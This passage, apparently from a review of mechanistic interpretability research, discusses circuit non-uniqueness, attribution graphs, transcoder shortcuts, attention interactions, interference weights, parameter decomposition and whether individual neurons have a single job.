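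Searches should therefore agree better if they keep all the inputs to each OR gate. The experimenters tested this by combining noising with denoising. For indirect object circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs of Edge Pruning then differed by about 90 fewer connections on average, and two runs of ACDC by about 22 fewer. So some non-uniqueness results from interactions, and a single diagram that includes the OR gates could replace many competing circuits.

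OR gates can't easily explain the results of Chen and colleagues, though. Every AND and ADDER connection should appear in every faithful circuit, and in the earlier labelling experiment 57 to 83 per cent of connections were one of these two types. But the 20 circuits, with about 930 connections each, had only 11 in common.

Different circuits may be equally accurate partly because accuracy ignores the size of the logit difference. If ten heads each add 1 to the logit difference, and the model is right whenever the total is positive, then any one of the heads is a perfectly accurate circuit, even though the heads do not interact. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that contributions to the output add up approximately linearly. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets produce almost the same total. If the margin in favor of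 the right answer is large enough, these sets all give that answer. Non-uniqueness is therefore evidence of interaction only if it remains when researchers require circuits to match the size of the logit difference.

### Controls for an entanglement index

Each of the three problems needs a different control. To check specificity, researchers can replace the atomic circuits with circuits of the same size for unrelated tasks. If the union of the addition and multiplication circuits gives a bridge fraction of 0.10 on two-step arithmetic, but the union of circuits for indirect objects and subject-verb agreement gives 0.12, the low value has little to do with arithmetic.

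To reduce the effect of instability, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three extractions per condition and keeping only the connections that appear in most of them. The atomic and joint searches should also use the same scoring method and similar templates, since changing either can lower the overlap even when the task stays the same.

Because different circuits can match the model equally well, researchers need to search for alternatives to the joint circuit they first find. They could adapt the penalty that Chen and colleagues used so that it discourages connections outside the union. If this search finds a joint circuit inside the union that matches the model as closely as the original did, the high bridge fraction resulted from which circuit was chosen rather than from a need for new components. Researchers should report the range of bridge fractions across equally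 faithful circuits instead of a single value.

This last test must keep only the selected connections. In the largest Pythia model, the core that all five conditions shared was about 12 per cent accurate when the researchers kept only those connections, but about 97 per cent accurate when they kept every outgoing connection of its components. A union can therefore appear to perform a combined task because of connections that no search selected.

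## From explanations of single prompts to a description of the whole model

Every circuit described so far comes from a limited set of prompts, but premise 6 is that explanations found on some inputs hold on all inputs. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small gives reason to doubt this, because the circuits for two groups of sentence templates hardly overlapped. Researchers can respond by explaining each prompt separately or by looking for a description that does not depend on the prompt. Anthropic has tried both. When explaining a single prompt, its researchers can hold several of the model's nonlinear steps fixed, which makes the explanation much simpler but limits what it covers.

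### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one token on one prompt. To build such graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using only a few learned features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

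activation of feature *i* = JumpReLU(*e<sub>i</sub>* · *x*)

rebuilt MLP output in layer *L* = sum of activation × *d<sub>i,L</sub>* over all features in layers 1 to *L*

Here *x* is the residual stream, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the direction that activates the feature, and *d<sub>i,L</sub>* is the vector the feature adds in layer *L*. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

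The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. When it replaced the MLP blocks, the model still chose the same next token on half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80 per cent confidence.)

A match on half the prompts is too loose to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the real and rebuilt outputs, as "error nodes". They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The result matches the original model exactly, and the input to each feature becomes a plain sum:

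input to feature *t* = sum of *a<sub>s</sub>* × *w<sub>s→t</sub>* over earlier nodes *s*

Each term is one arrow in the graph, where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of the earlier node and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the strength of its link to *t* on this prompt.

The only interactions left are at the features' thresholds, and addition shows why a model needs them. A feature's input is a sum, so its input for 1 + 4 plus its input for 2 + 3 must equal its input for 1 + 3 plus its input for 2 + 4. If the first two are positive, at least one of the others is too, even though those add up to 4 and 6, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. In the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, lookup features provide the extra step. One of them acts as an AND gate, activating when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Later features combine its output with rough estimates of the total.

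To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6 in 36. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that separate pathways handle the last digit and the rough size of the sum, but it did not predict exactly what happens when one pathway changes.

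### What the graph of one prompt leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues compare their simplified model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away. As two inputs become more alike, interaction terms shrink faster than single effects, so we would expect a graph built at a single point to show the fewest interactions. In perturbation tests, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change, but they diverged considerably more over later layers, especially in size.

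The graph also lists only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. This suppression is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. A feature that would take over if another failed would be missing for the same reason.

In some graphs, error nodes hide most of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for safety work, because unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

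Even a familiar behaviour can involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the problem worse because their features were more specialised. Ameisen and colleagues work around this by grouping related features by hand, but a group chosen for one prompt may not suit another.

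### Why attention goes where it does

Attribution graphs are computed with the attention weights fixed, so they leave out the interactions that determine where the model attends. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word, which is the interesting part of an induction circuit.

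Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. A head calculates the score for an earlier position by multiplying its query by that position's key. If each position's residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of *a<sub>i</sub>* × *b<sub>j</sub>* × *m<sub>ij</sub>* over all pairs, plus bias and error terms

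Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are the activations of feature *i* at the current position and feature *j* at the earlier position, and *m<sub>ij</sub>* comes from the head's weights. Each term is an interaction in the strict sense, since it is zero if either feature is inactive.

The best example is how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. With "yellow", the first set carries information from "banana" to features for plausible statements. With "red", the second set carries similar information to features for mismatched statements. The answer therefore depends on both words. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of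 this. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so this interaction is not limited to one prompt.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, heads also compensated for one another. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter features in 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they held the remaining heads' attention fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads, probably because later heads otherwise attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

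Softmax converts the scores into attention weights, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. The method lists the negative terms, but a researcher has to find the important ones by hand. The method also uses residual stream features instead of transcoder features, so effects that pass through MLP blocks are no longer linear, even on one prompt.

Attention heads may not be the right units for this. In preliminary work reported in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could each move information through any mixture of heads in a layer. When they restricted each feature to one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found signs that attention features extend across layers. Some of the interactions between heads in GPT-2 small could therefore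 come from dividing one mechanism into several parts.

### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder can reproduce a model's activations perfectly but compute them through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues found a likely case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Using transcoders that each write to only one layer, they found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer that write directly to later ones, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared from the graph. On average, paths from the prompt to the answer were 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones.

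The training objective gives a reason to expect such shortcuts. Besides the reconstruction error, it penalises each active feature by

λ × tanh(*c* × length of all the feature's output vectors combined × activation)

The tanh function levels off at 1, so one feature that writes to six layers adds at most λ to the penalty, whereas a chain of six features can add as much as 6λ. If both reproduce the MLP outputs equally well on the training text, the objective favours the single feature.

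A shortcut can hide an interaction between features. Suppose an early feature in the real model affects the answer only by activating a middle one. If the transcoder's early feature writes directly to the last layer, the graph shows a separate effect instead, which leads to a wrong prediction about the effect of disabling the middle feature. Perturbing the original model can expose such mistakes, but the published tests are coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

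The graphs were still informative. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. That is high enough for the graphs to help suggest which connections to test, but too low to trust a graph without testing it.

### Reading the weights instead

A model's weights are the same on every prompt, so an explanation that holds on all of them would have to come from the weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the task to working out the source of a compiled program. With features as the parts, the relevant quantity is the virtual weight between two of them, which is how strongly one feature's output feeds the other's input through the residual stream:

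virtual weight from *s* to *t* = (sum of the vectors *s* writes before *t* reads) · *e<sub>t</sub>*

The difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so writing one feature slightly changes the values read for others.

For example, a stream with two dimensions can hold three features, A, B and C, in directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature has a detector that measures the stream along that feature's direction and outputs zero if the result is negative. When only A is present, with strength 1, its detector outputs 1. The other two measure −0.5 and output 0, so the overlap causes no error. When A and B are both present with strength 1, their detectors each output only 0.5. Adding B has halved the reading of A, although the two features are unrelated. A researcher who saw only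 prompts with one feature at a time would never observe this interaction.

Virtual weights that arise from such overlaps are called interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues found many among the largest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, which linked it to apparently unrelated concepts. They reduced the problem by adjusting each weight for how often its two features are active together:

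adjusted weight = virtual weight × average of (*a<sub>s</sub>* × *a<sub>t</sub>*) ÷ average of *a<sub>t</sub>*

This made the list much easier to interpret. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero. The adjustment can therefore remove some of the strongest real interactions along with the interference.

### Interference in a tiny model

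Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct connections between its tokens, positions, 4,096 transcoder features and outputs. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, because each connected pair had its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

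They then gave each weight two scores:

effectiveness = ½ × average variance of the weight's effects on the logits, with each token weighted by its probability

helpfulness = average loss without the weight − average loss with it

Effectiveness approximates how much removing the weight changes the model's predictions, in either direction. Helpfulness is positive only if the weight makes the predictions better.

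One example is the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest virtual weight to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has is harmful. It is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, because other parts of the model outweigh it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E", the correct continuation, into second place.

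The most effective weights in the whole model were overwhelmingly helpful. In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, so the effectiveness score could not separate them there.

Turner and colleagues also removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Training had lowered this loss by about 4.9 nats, from 8.3 for uniform guessing to 3.4.

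| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Most of the connections are therefore dispensable, even when they are removed together. But 50 million numbers are far too many for anyone to read, and about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of the connections, roughly as many as the model had parameters, performance suffered badly.

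A better filter might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99 per cent would take 13.6 per cent. These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, so, like noising single heads, they miss weights that can substitute for each other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that removing many weights at once may have nonlinear effects.

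One transcoder feature shows how much the weights depend on each other. It activates on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. The position weights don't matter, because an almost equal and opposite contribution arrives through attention. The feature instead relies on negative weights from other kinds of blank space. Attention supplies a signal that the text is code, and these negative weights cancel it on every blank except a line break. Each weight is easy to state, but its function is clear only from the sum of all the paths into the feature.

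The study is good evidence that interference is real, partly because it examined connections between tokens and outputs, which need no interpretation, and the list of connections was still long and misleading. We don't know how the problem grows with model size, because the model studied had only one layer and no normalisation, and the exact measurements require too much computation for large models.

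### Parts that can be removed in any combination

Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would look sparser if divided into different parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for such parts by splitting up a model's weights. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and trains a separate network to estimate how important each one is on each token. The aim is for few subcomponents to be important at a time, and for any combination of the others to be removable without changing the output.

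The method is relevant to interactions because it considers removing subcomponents in "any combination". Suppose two subcomponents push an output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so a circuit without either would pass an ordinary faithfulness test. Removing just one does change the output, so both must count as important under this method. Palumbo and colleagues had sketched a test of every possible set, which Bushnaq and colleagues approximate by training against random removals and against removals optimised to do as much damage as possible.

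The method can still miss redundancy. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the output, the method can mark the first as important and the second as removable. Every combination it then tests includes the first, so removing the second never changes the output, and the explanation omits the backup.

They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 were important for any one token. Removing all the unimportant ones raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. An optimiser also searched for the most harmful combination of partial removals among the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The next table shows how far the predictions moved, measured as KL divergence.

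| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all weight matrices to zero gives 67.2, so a long enough search does more than half as much damage using only parts labelled unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues say complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the result still means the subcomponents can be removed in many combinations but not all.

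The evidence that the parts are stable is better. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000. This supports premise 5, since the number of parts does not seem to depend on how many the researcher allows. Transcoders, by contrast, divided their features more finely as they grew.

The method also gives a compact description of some interactions. One attention layer used 15 subcomponents to compute queries and 48 to compute keys. Most of them extended over all the layer's heads, which fits the finding by Jermyn and colleagues that single heads are the wrong units. Each head's attention scores are approximately a sum over the 720 possible query-key pairs of subcomponents. The strength of each pair depends on the distance between the two words and can be calculated almost entirely from the weights.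 A table of these strengths applies to every prompt, unlike an attribution graph. But the table covers only the scores, not the final attention weights. It also describes only one kind of interaction, and the 205 subcomponents important for a typical token form 20,910 pairs.

### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to prevent most connections from forming. Gao and colleagues, as summarised by Turner and colleagues, trained transformers with nearly all weights fixed at zero, then pruned them to find a circuit for each task. Sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, though larger models improved the trade-off. Drori repeated the approach and found that the resulting circuits were small and readable but could be unfaithful to what the model computes.

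Sparse weights limit how many parts can affect each other directly, but they don't make the remaining effects additive, since a neuron with only two inputs can still be an AND gate. They also don't ensure premise 4, which failed for some combined tasks in Sheng and Fu's sparse model.

### Neurons with one main job

Much of this work started from the belief that individual neurons are unreadable because they mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged that belief in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata argues that cat faces and car fronts share a V-shaped outline, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

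For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and Neel Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose.

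*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The same neuron could still contribute different concepts on different prompts, which premise 6 rules out.

If these findings hold up, they help with choosing the parts. Neurons belong to the model itself, so circuits made of them avoid the risk that a transcoder has learned a different mechanism. Arora, Wu and colleagues also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but they used a different method, which ignored all neurons below a fixed activation level.

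None of these results measures what neurons do together. Nanda objects in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of something quite different when it activates together with one for socks. An audit that labels neurons one at a time would miss this, just as tests of single inputs miss three-way parity. Labels also don't show which neurons matter on a given prompt. The connections between neurons in different layers probably contain interference too, even if each neuron's main function is clear.
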